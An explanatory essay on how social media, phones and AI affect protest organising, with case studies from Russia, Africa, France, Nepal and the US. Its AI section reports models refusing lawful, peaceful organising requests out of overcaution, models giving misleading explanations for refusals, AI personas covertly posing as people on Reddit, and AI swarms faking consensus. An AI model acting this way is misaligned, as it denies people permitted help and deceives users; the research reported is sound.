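Places with many social media users often have many protests, but they also tend to have more students and young people, who might have protested anyway. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) avoids this problem in a study of VK, a network similar to Facebook that was the most popular in Russia.

Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. He invited students through a university forum and approved each account himself. The students drew in friends and relatives in their home cities, who drew in others. As a result, cities that had sent more students to the university in Durov's time still had more VK users in 2011.

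Suppose two similar cities each sent 50 students to the same university over ten years. The first city sent 30 of them while Durov, VK's founder, was studying there, and the second sent 20. The first city started using VK earlier, for reasons that probably had nothing to do with politics. If it also had more protest in 2011, VK is a likely cause.

Enikolopov and colleagues applied this reasoning to the protests that spread across Russia after fraud in the December 2011 parliamentary election. Using data on 625 cities, they estimated that 10 percent more VK users in a city raised the chance of a protest on the first weekend by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent. The number of students who had attended university a few years before or after Durov had no such effect, and VK use in 2011 did not predict where people had protested before VK existed.

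In *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) report that they had used the wrong coordinates for 58 of the cities. The original analysis controlled for each city's distance from Moscow and from Saint Petersburg, and with the right coordinates these two distances were almost perfectly correlated. Including both made the link between Durov's fellow students and VK use nearly vanish, and the statistic that measures the link's strength, which researchers usually want to be at least 10, fell from 11 to 0.7. When they used driving distances instead of straight-line distances, it rose to 14, and the estimates became 4.3 percentage points and 18 percent.

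This correction is reasonable, since Russian air travel was poor at the time and students probably came by road. Leaving out one of the two distances also restores most of the link. But the result is less secure than it first looked because it depends on how distance is measured, and the size of the effect is very uncertain. The data are consistent with 10 percent more VK users raising the chance of a protest by anywhere from about 2 to 12 percentage points. The estimate for the number of protesters is even less precise, partly because most cities had none and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

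VK seems to have helped people who were already unhappy to organise, rather than making more people unhappy. Support for the government was, if anything, higher where more people used VK. *Social media and protest participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2023), a shorter account of the same team's research, explains that activists in almost every city with a protest created a VK community where people could exchange practical details. Protests were smaller where social media users were split between VK and Facebook, even though news of the fraud spread on both. VK made no difference until enough people in a city had joined.

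VK's effect on protest was stronger in larger cities. It therefore seems to have added to the advantages of living among many people, perhaps because a crowd of strangers has more need to agree on a time and place than a few dozen acquaintances do. If it had made up for a lack of neighbours, it should have mattered most in small towns. The protests took the Russian government by surprise, and Enikolopov and colleagues warn that the result may not hold where a government is prepared.

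### Mobile phones and recessions in Africa

Even simple phones can help people protest. Manacorda and Tesei (2019), in *Liberation Technology*, divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across and tracked phone coverage and protest in each from 1998 to 2012. To test whether coverage caused protest, they used lightning, which damages phone equipment and so slowed the spread of coverage in stormy areas. There is little reason to think that lightning affects protest in any other way, and before mobile phones were available, stormy and calm areas did not differ in how much people protested.

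Manacorda and Tesei found that phone coverage in Africa made no difference to protest on average, but increased it when the economy was doing badly. If a country's growth rate fell by 4 percentage points, protests per head rose by 8 to 23 percent more in an area with full coverage than in an area with none, depending on which records of protest they used. Africans' survey answers about whether they had protested themselves followed the same pattern, which suggests that the result wasn't just due to phones making protests easier for reporters to hear about.

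In the surveys, a person's chance of protesting rose by about 6.5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of fellow citizens who protested. People with phones seemed to respond more strongly both to a bad economy and to other people's protesting. According to *Liberation Technology*, the researchers' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, better information and better coordination each explain about half of the effect of phones.

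As in Russia, the effect was larger in urban areas. Most coverage in these years allowed little more than calls and texts, so the study cannot show what smartphones did later. *Facebook Causes Protests* (2021), which covers many countries, reports the largest effects where governments are either barely or highly accountable to citizens, and no sign that people gave up other kinds of political participation. This is evidence against the worry that people who complain online feel they have done their part.

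### Yellow vests at the roundabouts

The French yellow vests are probably the best example of a dispersed population that organised online. In autumn 2018, people angry about rising fuel taxes shared a call on Facebook to block roads on 17 November. The Interior Ministry counted about 290,000 people at more than 2,000 sites that day, an average of roughly 140 per site. Many wore the reflective vests that French drivers must keep in their cars, and other drivers could show support by putting theirs on the dashboard.

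Pierre Boyer and colleagues (2020), in *Les déterminants de la mobilisation des Gilets jaunes*, compared a map of the blockades with data on local Facebook groups. Places with more online activity generally had more blockades, though the match was not exact. Long commutes were an important predictor of protest, so living far from work gave people a shared grievance even though it made meeting harder. In later work, Boyer and colleagues found that the first blockades led people to set up many new local Facebook groups.

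At the roundabouts, strangers built huts, lit fires and ate together for weeks. The roundabouts served some of the purposes of a town square for people from scattered villages and housing estates, and also let them stop traffic. They found out through Facebook where to go, but they met face to face, within a short drive of home.

The government suspended the fuel tax rise on 4 December and soon abandoned it. On 10 December President Macron announced further measures worth about 10 billion euros, including help for low-paid workers. It is hard to say how much of this the roundabout protests achieved, because rioters had also fought police around the Arc de Triomphe on 1 December. The government might have held out longer against 2,000 peaceful roadblocks alone, or against a Paris riot with no support elsewhere.

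The movement won these concessions without becoming an organisation. When eight people came forward as spokespeople in late November, other yellow vests rejected them, and talks with the prime minister failed. By March 2019 the ministry counted fewer than 50,000 protesters on a typical Saturday. Lists linked to the movement won less than 1 percent of the vote in that May's European election. With nobody to negotiate for them, the yellow vests had little say in what the 10 billion euros paid for.

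### An assembly on Discord

Nepal's protesters used an online service to gather a crowd and to make a decision. In early September 2025 the government blocked 26 social media platforms. On 8 September young people, already angry about corruption, marched on parliament in Kathmandu, and police killed 19 people across the country. The next day crowds set fire to the parliament building, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned.

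The protesters in Nepal had nobody to speak for them. Thousands of them went to a server on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. The youth organisation Hami Nepal ran the server, which had more than 100,000 members. The protesters argued there about who should lead an interim government, held polls, and chose Sushila Karki, a former chief justice with a reputation for opposing corruption. Karki took office on 12 September and called an election for March 2026.

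The Discord meeting let tens of thousands of people hear the same debate, compare candidates and see the result at once, all of which is difficult for a crowd in a square. Nepalis could take part from a mountain village or from a job in the Gulf. But only several thousand people voted, in a country of about 30 million. The organisers could not reliably check who was a citizen or stop someone from voting with two accounts. The most active members were also young and comfortable online, so the poll was a poor guide to what the country wanted.

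The poll also had no legal force. The government fell because of what happened in the streets of the capital and other cities, and Karki became prime minister because the army and the president were then willing to deal with the protesters. If the same 100,000 people had chosen a prime minister on Discord a month earlier, Oli could have ignored them. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, an essay by Chenoweth and Matthew Cebul, attributes the wider wave of youth protest to economic insecurity, exclusion from power and corruption. None of these causes is technological, although technology may affect how quickly people act on them.

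### More than a thousand American counties

A distributed protest takes place in many places on the same day, so few people have to travel far. The "No Kings" protests against President Trump on 14 June 2025 are a large example. The Crowd Counting Consortium, a group of researchers who have recorded American protests since 2017, found protests that month in nearly 38 percent of counties, close to the record of just under 40 percent set during the Black Lives Matter protests of summer 2020. Protests also reached at least a fifth of counties in four consecutive months of 2025, which never happened in Trump's first term.

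From April to August, more than half of the counties with protests had voted for Trump in 2024. Protests this widespread had to reach many counties that he won. In June, 38 percent of the country's roughly 3,100 counties held protests, which is nearly 1,200. Kamala Harris won fewer than 500 counties, most of them populous, so even if all of those held a protest, about 700 of the protest counties must have voted for Trump. The protesters in a county that Trump won by 30 points may also all have voted for Harris.

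Some press reports have mistakenly applied a nationwide increase in participation to Trump-voting counties. An interview published by Harvard Kennedy School (2025) may have added to the confusion, because Chenoweth, who co-founded the consortium, answers a question about Trump counties with the nationwide numbers.

| Protesters per 10,000 residents | Trump's first term | Second term, to August 2025 |
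|---|---|---|
| All counties with a confirmed crowd count | 40 | 65 |
| Counties Trump won by at least 5 points, monthly average | 2 | 7 or 8 |

The two rows are not comparable because the Ash Center does not make clear whether the nationwide figures are monthly. The last cell gives a range because the Ash Center reports 8, while *The resistance reaches into Trump country*, Waging Nonviolence's version of the same article, reports 7.

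The nationwide average also leaves out counties where nobody confirmed a crowd count, so it does not mean that 65 in every 10,000 Americans protested. The average could rise just because more counties entered the data. Suppose ten counties had 40 protesters per 10,000 residents in both terms, and ten more entered the data in the second term with 90 per 10,000. The average would rise from 40 to 65. Small counties can easily have such high rates, since 90 per 10,000 is only 18 people in a county of 2,000.

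Counts of small protests are also unreliable. One version of the article gives 20 participants for a March 2025 protest at Mammoth Cave National Park in Kentucky, and the other gives 150. Both versions describe a crowd of 2,000 in Kingsport, Tennessee, as close to 10 percent of the city's population, but Kingsport had about 55,000 residents in 2020, so the crowd equaled less than 4 percent. That is still a remarkable turnout in a county that Trump won by 54 points.

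The Daily Yonder, a news site about rural America, made its own count for 14 June. In the version published in Forward Kentucky's *‘No Kings’ protests across rural America biggest to date*, at least 600 rural communities held protests, in every state except New Jersey, Delaware and Rhode Island. Attendance reported by organisers in 391 of them totalled about 193,000 to 242,000 people, or roughly 490 to 620 per protest. A few large crowds raise that average, including one of at least 7,000 people in Traverse City, Michigan, while the protest in Hamburg, Arkansas, had one person.

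"Rural" here means outside a metropolitan area, which includes some sizeable towns. Concord, the capital of New Hampshire, counts as rural and had one of the two largest protests. The roughly 5,000 people outside its state house were hardly isolated. Most of these rural protesters could walk or drive to a town center, and many probably already knew other people there.

The protest in Cortez, Colorado, a town of about 9,000, shows how much can depend on a few local people. Around 700 people lined the main street. Julia Anderson had started a local chapter of Indivisible, a national progressive network, only two months earlier, and members of the League of Women Voters helped to organise the protest. National groups supplied a shared date and slogan, but people who lived nearby found the speakers, spread the word and stood on the pavement. Some who came had recently moved to the area and wanted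 to meet like-minded people, so the protest also created ties.

The day resembled the ten-town example, in which each town sees only its own residents until someone announces a national total. Anderson told the Daily Yonder that a small town's protest makes a statement if "every little community is doing it". Photographs and maps of other protests showed people in Cortez that they were part of something larger. This is evidence that online coordination can link many small gatherings, but not that it can produce a protest among people who have no town, club or acquaintances in common.

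Distributed protests also give up the leverage of a crowd outside the president's office, but they may gain leverage over local leaders. In the interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Chenoweth explains that movements often succeed by persuading business, religious, labour and civic leaders to stop supporting their opponents. Those leaders live in particular communities, and a hardware store owner may pay more attention to 75 customers on the main street than to a million strangers in Washington. Whether local leaders did change sides after June 2025 remains to be studied.

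Verified figures for 2026 are scarcer. On 28 March, NPR (2026) reported that millions had joined a third round of No Kings protests in cities and small towns, including Driggs, Idaho, and Shelbyville, Kentucky, but it gave no count. Organisers of national protests have an incentive to announce large numbers, and it takes longer to add up more than a thousand crowds than to estimate a single crowd.

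### Two dozen people outside OpenAI

Organizing protests in many places is easier than getting many people to attend them. On 20 October 2026, activists held a national walkout to demand a freeze on AI development. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), rallies took place in 50 American cities and college campuses. About two dozen people attended the rally outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco.

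Irreplaceable, the organisation behind the walkout, had launched only in August. Its web page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, invited visitors to sign the demand, find a local walkout or host a new one. The page also listed more than 20 partners, including National Nurses United, Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group. The campaign had the software and allies to spread across the country within weeks.

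The number of places in a distributed protest is a weak measure of support, since one enthusiast with an internet connection can add a place. If all 50 rallies had been the size of the one in San Francisco, the total would have been about 1,200 people, fewer than stood along one street in Kingsport. Other rallies may have been larger, though, and a campus rally may have drawn hundreds.

The comparison with No Kings is partly unfair because the walkout fell on a Tuesday and asked people to leave work or class, which is harder than giving up a Saturday afternoon. No Kings organisers could also draw on local groups that had been protesting against Trump since 2017, while few towns had a group focused mainly on AI. Two dozen people at OpenAI's door could not interrupt its work. The company's engineers could, but they had the most to lose by walking out.

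### What the Tea Party rallies left behind

Large rallies often take place where a movement is already strong, so a good election result there afterwards may not be due to the rally. Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and Yanagizawa-Drott (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used the weather to address this problem.

On 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns were due, supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies in more than 500 places. Fewer people came where it rained. Madestam and colleagues compared counties that were equally likely to have rain at that time of year, so chance determined which of them had rain that day. Later differences between the dry counties, which had larger rallies, and the rainy ones therefore probably came from the rallies.

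Counties with dry weather on the day of the rallies later had more active local Tea Party groups, and people there gave more money to the cause. More of them voted Republican in the 2010 congressional elections. Their representatives also voted more conservatively, which suggests that politicians took notice. The effect on votes was much larger than the number of extra people at the rallies, so those who attended must have persuaded others.

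Rain usually covers several neighbouring counties, so the study contains fewer independent comparisons than counties. Weather can also affect many things besides rallies, though a shower on one April afternoon is unlikely to change an election 18 months later except through its effect on the rallies. Madestam and colleagues checked that rain on other April days did not have the same effect.

The comparison between rainy and dry counties during the Tea Party rallies is some of the best evidence that a distributed protest can have lasting effects, and it concerns people who met in person. Dry weather helped because more people gathered in the same place, where they could exchange phone numbers and agree to meet again. People in the rainy counties could read about the rallies online, but their groups still ended up weaker. The Tea Party also had help that many movements lack, including well-funded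 national organisations and sympathetic television coverage. Researchers could use the same method to test whether the No Kings protests affected the 2026 midterm elections. The national result alone cannot show this, because voters had many other reasons for their choices.

### Crowds that arrive before the organisation

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that easy mobilisation can leave a movement weaker than it looks. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging more than 2,000 buses, plus food, toilets and a sound system for about 250,000 people. This was tedious, but it taught them to settle disagreements, share out work and trust each other. The march also showed politicians that its organisers could do other difficult things, such as register voters.

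By 2011 a few people with social media accounts could call a large crowd into a square within days. Tufekci argues that such a crowd may not have practised making decisions together. When the government offers a concession or clears the square, nobody has the authority to accept, refuse or change tactics, and people tend to repeat the protest that worked the first time. The yellow vests' quarrel over spokespeople fits this description closely. So do the campaigns on Dynamo, a website for workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which stalled until somebody set a deadline and drafted a document.

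On this argument, the size of a protest has become a weaker sign of the organisation behind it. If protesters need a year of work to bring 100,000 people to the capital, a government can infer that they have a strong organisation, but a crowd of the same size assembled in a week might be gone by the end of the month. Online tools could therefore raise turnout and lower the leverage that each protester provides.

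Fast protests sometimes produce organisations. The Tea Party rallies did, and Indivisible, which began as an online guide for people who wanted to resist Trump, grew into a network of local chapters that could still fill Cortez's main street in 2025. Organisations built by slower methods did not always last either. The Grange lost most of its members within about five years of its peak.

The yellow vests and Nepal's protesters also forced governments to give way, though neither had a lasting organisation. A movement can stop a tax or remove a prime minister if enough people refuse to accept them, but drafting a budget or holding a new government to its promises takes people who keep turning up to meetings. Tufekci's argument is therefore probably strongest for movements that want to build something new.

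It is also unclear what France's commuters would have done without the internet. They might have slowly formed an organisation with branches and elected leaders, but they might equally have complained about diesel prices without organising at all. It may therefore be fairer to compare the fragile movement they formed online with no movement than with such an organisation.

Some organisers now use social media to recruit people and do the rest of their work elsewhere. An August 2026 article in Waging Nonviolence, a publication about protest movements, argues that movements can still find people on social media but must organise them elsewhere, and that they tend to skip the step between finding people and organising them. In an op-ed about the second No Kings protest, Liz McKenna urged its supporters to combine protest with sustained organising across party lines.

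### Why fewer campaigns succeed

Chenoweth's figures on civil resistance seem to support Tufekci. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth examined nonviolent campaigns to bring down a government or win independence. About 65 percent of these campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, compared with fewer than 34 percent since 2010, when social media became common. Average peak participation also fell, from about 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent.

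Chenoweth also considers explanations other than online organising. Governments have learned to divide movements and arrest organisers without committing massacres that would turn the public against the government. More campaigns have a violent fringe, which frightens away potential supporters. Many campaigns also rely on marches and neglect strikes and other ways of withdrawing cooperation.

The success rate of campaigns can fall while the number of successes rises. Suppose 20 campaigns begin in a decade when organising is hard, and 13 (65 percent) succeed. Then online tools make it easy to start a campaign, and 40 weaker ones also begin, of which 8 succeed. The success rate falls to 35 percent (21 of 60), although the original 20 did as well as before. The number of new campaigns rose sharply after 2010, so the addition of weaker campaigns probably explains part of the actual fall in the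 success rate.

Violent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that about 26 percent of them succeeded between 1900 and 2006, but since 2010 the figure has been around 8 percent. Guerrillas do not usually recruit through public posts on social media, so the drop in their success rate suggests a cause that affects both violent and nonviolent campaigns, such as better-prepared governments.

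Chenoweth argues that movements rely too heavily on marches. NPR's *Nationwide May Day protests pick up mantle of 'No Kings'* (2026) reports that organisers of the 1 May 2026 protests also called for a boycott of work, school and shopping, and that thousands turned out across the country. In many cities this looked much like any other day of rallies, but in North Carolina about 20 school districts closed because so many staff planned to be absent.

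Those teachers, bus drivers and cafeteria workers had an educators' association and did not depend on a hashtag. It was the third time in eight years that educators there had demonstrated for more school funding. Phones no doubt helped them agree on a day, since they worked in buildings scattered across a large state, but they were able to close the schools because their work was needed to run them.

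## When AI runs the channels that people coordinate through

People who meet can check what they hear against what they see. If a report says a protest has failed, people in the full square can see that it is false, but someone in a village 50 kilometres away may have only the report. Such reports often arrive through an AI-mediated platform, an online service where AI ranks, removes, writes, summarises or answers the messages people see. Whoever controls the platform can therefore mislead scattered people more easily than people who live close together.

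In the ten-town example, all hundred people act if every town receives a truthful national head count. If a platform instead shows half the true number, rounded down, only one person acts. The person with threshold 0 acts, but the platform then shows zero, so the person with threshold 1 stays at home. If the towns are sorted, all ten people in town 0 still act because they can see each other, but the platform shows five and nobody in the next town joins them. If all hundred stood in one square, the false count would make no difference.

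The protest in this example is easy to stop because only one person is willing to go first. But suppose five people would go first and the other 95 had thresholds from 1 to 95. A truthful count would bring out all 100, but if people relied on the halved count, turnout would stop at nine. Lying can also backfire. In the earlier case, where people go only if they see fewer than 30 others going, halving the count would raise turnout from 30 to 60.

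There appears to be no public evidence that a platform has falsified a head count in this way. Researchers know more about subtler kinds of influence.

### What a feed shows and hides

The clearest evidence that a platform's display can change political behaviour predates generative AI. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a running count of people who said they had voted, with pictures of friends who had. A smaller group saw only the count, and another saw neither. Bond and colleagues (2012) compared a sample of these users with public voting records and found that the pictures raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points. The count alone had no effect, which supports the idea that people respond more to friends than to large numbers of strangers. The effect per person was tiny, but a platform that showed the pictures only to 10 million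 supporters of one party could gain that party about 40,000 votes.

Ranking can also hide friends' posts from one another. Suppose a woman will join a march only after seeing two friends say they are going, and exactly two have said so. If her feed independently has a 50 percent chance of showing her each post, she has only a 25 percent chance of seeing both. This can happen without anyone targeting the march, if the ranking system favours funny videos over notices of meetings.

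In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's ranking system without the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked feed or a chronological one, chosen at random. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on current issues. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties did not change.

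People who switched the ranking off did not move back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the ranked feed leads people to follow conservative activists, and they keep following them after switching it off. About 14 percent of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one political activist, compared with 12 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. This is the result closest to organising, but the difference could be due to chance. If the explanation is right, a law that let users turn ranking off would do little for people if the ranking had already shaped whom they follow.

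Other experiments have found smaller effects. When researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones during the 2020 election, users' political attitudes did not measurably change. That experiment only switched ranking off, so it could have missed the kind of lasting effect found on X. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* describes a ten-day experiment in 2024 in which researchers moved hostile partisan posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 X users. Seeing fewer of these posts warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

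None of the experiments on ranked feeds measured whether people went to a protest, and none can show what an owner wanted. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk owned the company. The conservative tilt on X in 2023 may therefore have begun as a side effect of promoting whatever kept people reading, even though Musk owned X by then and later endorsed Trump.

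### Refusing to help people organise

Deletion is easier to connect with intent. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected posts from Chinese social media before censors could delete them, then checked which ones had disappeared. Censors often left up harsh criticism of the government but tended to delete posts about events that could draw crowds, even posts that supported the government. The researchers later submitted their own posts to about 100 Chinese sites and found the same pattern. Rulers can use criticism to identify corrupt officials, but a crowd may be dangerous to them regardless of why it gathered.

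AI assistants can apply a similar restriction before anyone has written a post. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI models for help with lawful, peaceful politics. Some requests were only to express an opinion, such as writing a statement against a policy. Others were to organise people, for instance in a petition campaign against it. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the word for the government and the names of two cities. The city pairs were Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, and Kingsport and Fairhaven, with the last pair meant to be fictional.

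Models from Chinese companies refused more often when the cities named in the request were Chinese. They also refused requests to organise more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the request was for a peaceful rally in support of the government. These comparisons are convincing because the same model received nearly the same words each time. The evidence for a difference between Chinese and American models is much weaker. The gap in their refusal rates was 18 percentage points wider for political requests than for other harmful ones, but shuffling the models' nationalities at random produced a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.

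Chinese rules require AI companies to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability, so the refusals may be deliberate. Liu and colleagues cannot separate the effect of these rules from the effects of training data or the companies' own choices. Some refusals also look overcautious, because the Chinese models refused requests for criticism that involved no organising, which human censors have often tolerated. Companies probably get into more trouble for allowing too much than for blocking too much, which could explain the caution.

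Caution can limit political information elsewhere too. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) examines the reasons that two OpenAI models and China's DeepSeek gave for refusing to repeat Wikipedia text on social issues. The stated reasons were length, content policy, misinformation and legal risk. One model refused to repeat text from "Tech bro", an article with a section on support for Trump, on the grounds that the article made recent claims about real people that the model could not verify. Models are trained to produce such explanations, so the explanations are poor evidence of why a model refused.

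Outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the person who made the request sees an AI model's refusal. If ten people in ten towns each ask for help with the same petition and get a vague answer, each may assume that they worded the request badly. Someone who wants a leaflet enough can still write it themselves or reword the request. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most were not the hardest to get around. Refusals probably matter most to people who were only slightly interested, because a little extra effort is enough to put them off.

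### Supporters who do not exist

Governments faked public opinion online long before they could automate it. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) estimated that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year, written mostly by its own employees. The writers praised China and changed the subject, and rarely argued with critics. They often posted in bursts when protest seemed likely.

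AI could produce such posts without the employees. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn mainly of a future risk, that groups of AI agents could join online communities, imitate their members and create a false impression of agreement. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about Africa, distinguishes such swarms from fake personas directed by people. It finds that components such as memory and consistent personalities are already emerging, but that nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used.

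Individual AI personas can pass as people. In 2025, University of Zurich researchers revealed that they had posted more than a thousand AI-written comments under invented identities on a Reddit debating forum, whose moderators hadn't known until the researchers told them. But the comments were meant to change opinions, which is easier than persuading strangers to risk arrest.

Suspicion of fake accounts can do harm even when every account is real. Suppose 1,000 real people sign up for a march, but everyone has heard about bots and assumes half the names are fake. They will behave as if 500 people were coming, just as they would if the platform had halved the count. People in the same town can ask each other in person, but people who have never met need some other proof, such as the joining codes that Mechanical Turk workers used on Dynamo.

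### Finding the organisers

If a police officer can read 2,000 messages a day, reading a million a day would take 500 officers. AI can read them all, but it may not identify the right people. Suppose 100 of a million users are organisers, and a system correctly flags 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag about 10,000 people, and fewer than one in a hundred of them will be organisers. This would be nearly useless to a government that needs evidence for a trial, but it might satisfy one that only wants to frighten people or that has more AI to examine the 10,000.

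Scattered people are more exposed to this kind of monitoring because they have to write what others could say in person, while people who gather in cities are more exposed to cameras. The best evidence that AI monitoring reduces protest is about cameras. Beraja and colleagues (2023) found that local authorities in China bought more facial-recognition software after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

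Evidence about AI that reads messages mostly shows that governments want to use it. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department planned to use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. That September a federal judge ruled that the government's wider campaign against pro-Palestinian foreign students and academics had unlawfully deterred them from speaking. The ruling does not show how much AI contributed to deterring them.

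A platform that helps organisers can change hands. Pavel Durov, whose social network VK helped Russians to protest in 2011, said in 2014 that the security service had demanded data on the organisers of Ukrainian protest groups. He says he refused, and he lost control of the company soon afterwards. VK now belongs to owners close to the Russian state, and its users' old friend lists, photographs and group memberships stayed on its servers when it changed owners.

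### What AI can do for organisers

Organisers can use AI too. *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, 2025) reports on a December 2024 workshop at Harvard, where activists, social scientists and technologists suggested using AI to research opponents, adapt messages for different audiences, settle internal disputes and teach nonviolent tactics. A second workshop a year later, which Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian (2026) describe in *AI for Democracy Movements*, added translation to the list, along with rehearsals in which an AI model plays the government and responds to a movement's plans.

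Several of these uses would help scattered groups in particular. A member who has missed a hundred messages could read a summary, and a group that speaks three languages could hold one discussion. AI could also save organisers time. Writing to 300 volunteers at ten minutes each takes an organiser 50 hours. If AI drafts cut this to two minutes each, the organiser gains 40 hours to meet people in person.

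A newcomer may also learn to organise by handling those 300 messages. People at the second workshop worried that automating routine tasks would leave beginners without a way to get involved, and that too much AI would crowd out personal relationships. They agreed that people should keep control of strategy. But some who had used chatbots to contact supporters were surprised that many supporters responded well even when they knew they were talking to a machine, perhaps because it answered what they had said.

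The workshops offer mostly examples rather than measurements. Russian activists used an algorithm to examine footage from polling stations during the 2018 election. It counted people entering and voting, and flagged odd movements around the ballot boxes, which helped the activists identify likely ballot stuffing. The software worked, but it depended on footage that the government controlled and then stopped releasing. As of April 2026, the field still lacked a rigorous evaluation of promising tools. Chenoweth and colleagues planned one for that autumn and winter.

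The best-measured result comes from a study that did not involve protest. Tessler and colleagues (2024) had small groups of British people discuss divisive policies in writing, and trained an AI system to draft statements that a whole group could support. People preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. Such a system might help with the bitter arguments that drove union members out of their online groups. However, the participants only had to endorse a statement, not go on strike for it.

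### Whether governments would permit it

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects governments to keep the most capable AI for themselves and to deny citizens any that could organise a coup or an effective protest. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he argues that democracies can tolerate protesters blocking roads because most people have jobs to go to. If 30 or 40 percent of the population had nothing but free time, and AI to help them campaign, he thinks the state would have to restrict protest or collapse. He argues that the state would also lose a reason to let people move freely, since the economy would no longer need them at work.

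His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, points out that people would still have a strong interest in defending their rights, and perhaps the wealth to do it. The 1930s are also a reason for doubt, because free time alone turned few unemployed Americans into activists, and the government responded with more relief. AI might lead more of the unemployed to become activists.

Open-weight models are another difficulty for Duvenaud's prediction. Anyone can download one, and many are small enough to run on a laptop without the internet, so no company can withdraw them or read what people ask. A government cannot easily recall copies that thousands of people already have. An organiser also does not need the best model to translate a leaflet or draw up a rota, and the yellow vests organised without an AI assistant, using a date and a Facebook post.

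Open models would be less help if organisers had to outwit a government with better AI, for example to evade its monitoring. The largest open models need expensive computers, which governments could restrict, and companies could stop releasing new open models. Downloading a model doesn't necessarily remove its political limits. Liu and colleagues found that open-weight models were also more likely to refuse requests about China, although people with some technical skill can retrain them to refuse less. Organisers who write a plan on a private laptop also still need a way to get it to other people.

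AI cannot give citizens leverage either. Duvenaud mentions the Canadian truckers who blocked the centre of Ottawa for about three weeks in 2022 to protest vaccine rules. He says that in future nobody will have big trucks, and governments will find it easier to take away whatever people use for civil disobedience. If the trucks drove themselves, their owners could order them to leave. Even if excellent AI helped citizens organise a blockade perfectly, they would then have only their own bodies to block the road with.

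### Ways round a hostile channel

| Fallback | What it gets round | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted messaging | A platform that reads, ranks or deletes messages | Shutdowns, informers, seized phones |
| Mesh apps | Loss of the internet | Distance, removal from app stores |
| Platforms people can leave with their contacts | An unfair owner | Shutdowns, friends who stay behind |
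| Local meetings | Any loss or distortion of online messages | Distance, informers, police |

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipients can read a message, so the company that carries it cannot rank or delete it based on its content. Signal encrypts group chats this way, but Telegram does not. A government can make a messaging app harder to use without breaking its encryption. In August 2025 Russia restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram while promoting Max, a messaging app from the company that runs VK.

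Encrypted apps cannot send a message to the next town when the whole network is down. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (2026) counts at least 313 deliberate shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most on record. Many had nothing to do with protest, since conflict was the most common trigger for the third year running, according to Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns*. But Tanzania cut the internet for five days during its election in October 2025. Iran imposed a near-total blackout on 8 January 2026 amid widespread protests and reportedly targeted Starlink satellite connections, according to TechRadar's *Internet censorship hit 'half the world’s population' in 2025, Surfshark warns* (2026).

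Shutdowns are expensive because they also stop card payments and business calls. A government that could use AI to hide only messages urging people to gather would need shutdowns less. The record number of shutdowns suggests that many governments cannot yet control online messages so precisely, or doubt they could do it in time.

### Messages without the internet

In the summer of 2026, young protesters in Delhi who called themselves the Cockroach Janata Party demanded that the education minister resign over leaked exam papers. The authorities suspended mobile internet and disrupted the metro. Ullekh describes in *CJP Protests* how protesters turned to mesh apps such as Bitchat and Bridgefy, which pass messages from phone to phone by Bluetooth, without a mobile network.

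On 23 July an Indian cybercrime agency told GitHub, Google and Apple to remove three such apps within three hours. The agency said terrorists and criminals could use Bitchat to keep communicating despite lawful restrictions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Protesters Use Bitchat to Bypass Internet Shutdown; Govt Seeks Takedown* (2026). The Lowy Institute's *Cockroach Janata Party* reports that the apps stayed available and that the agency reportedly withdrew its notices once they became public. Downes (2026) says instead in *bitchat* that GitHub, which hosted the code, complied, but that this mattered little because other people had copies.

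When the protests surged again in October, the government tried different regulations, and Bitchat disappeared from Apple's and Google's Indian app stores. Downes points out that phones are controlled platforms too. People who already had the app could keep it, and Android users could share it by Bluetooth, but new users with iPhones had no easy way to get it. Movements that expect a shutdown therefore need to install their tools while app stores still offer them.

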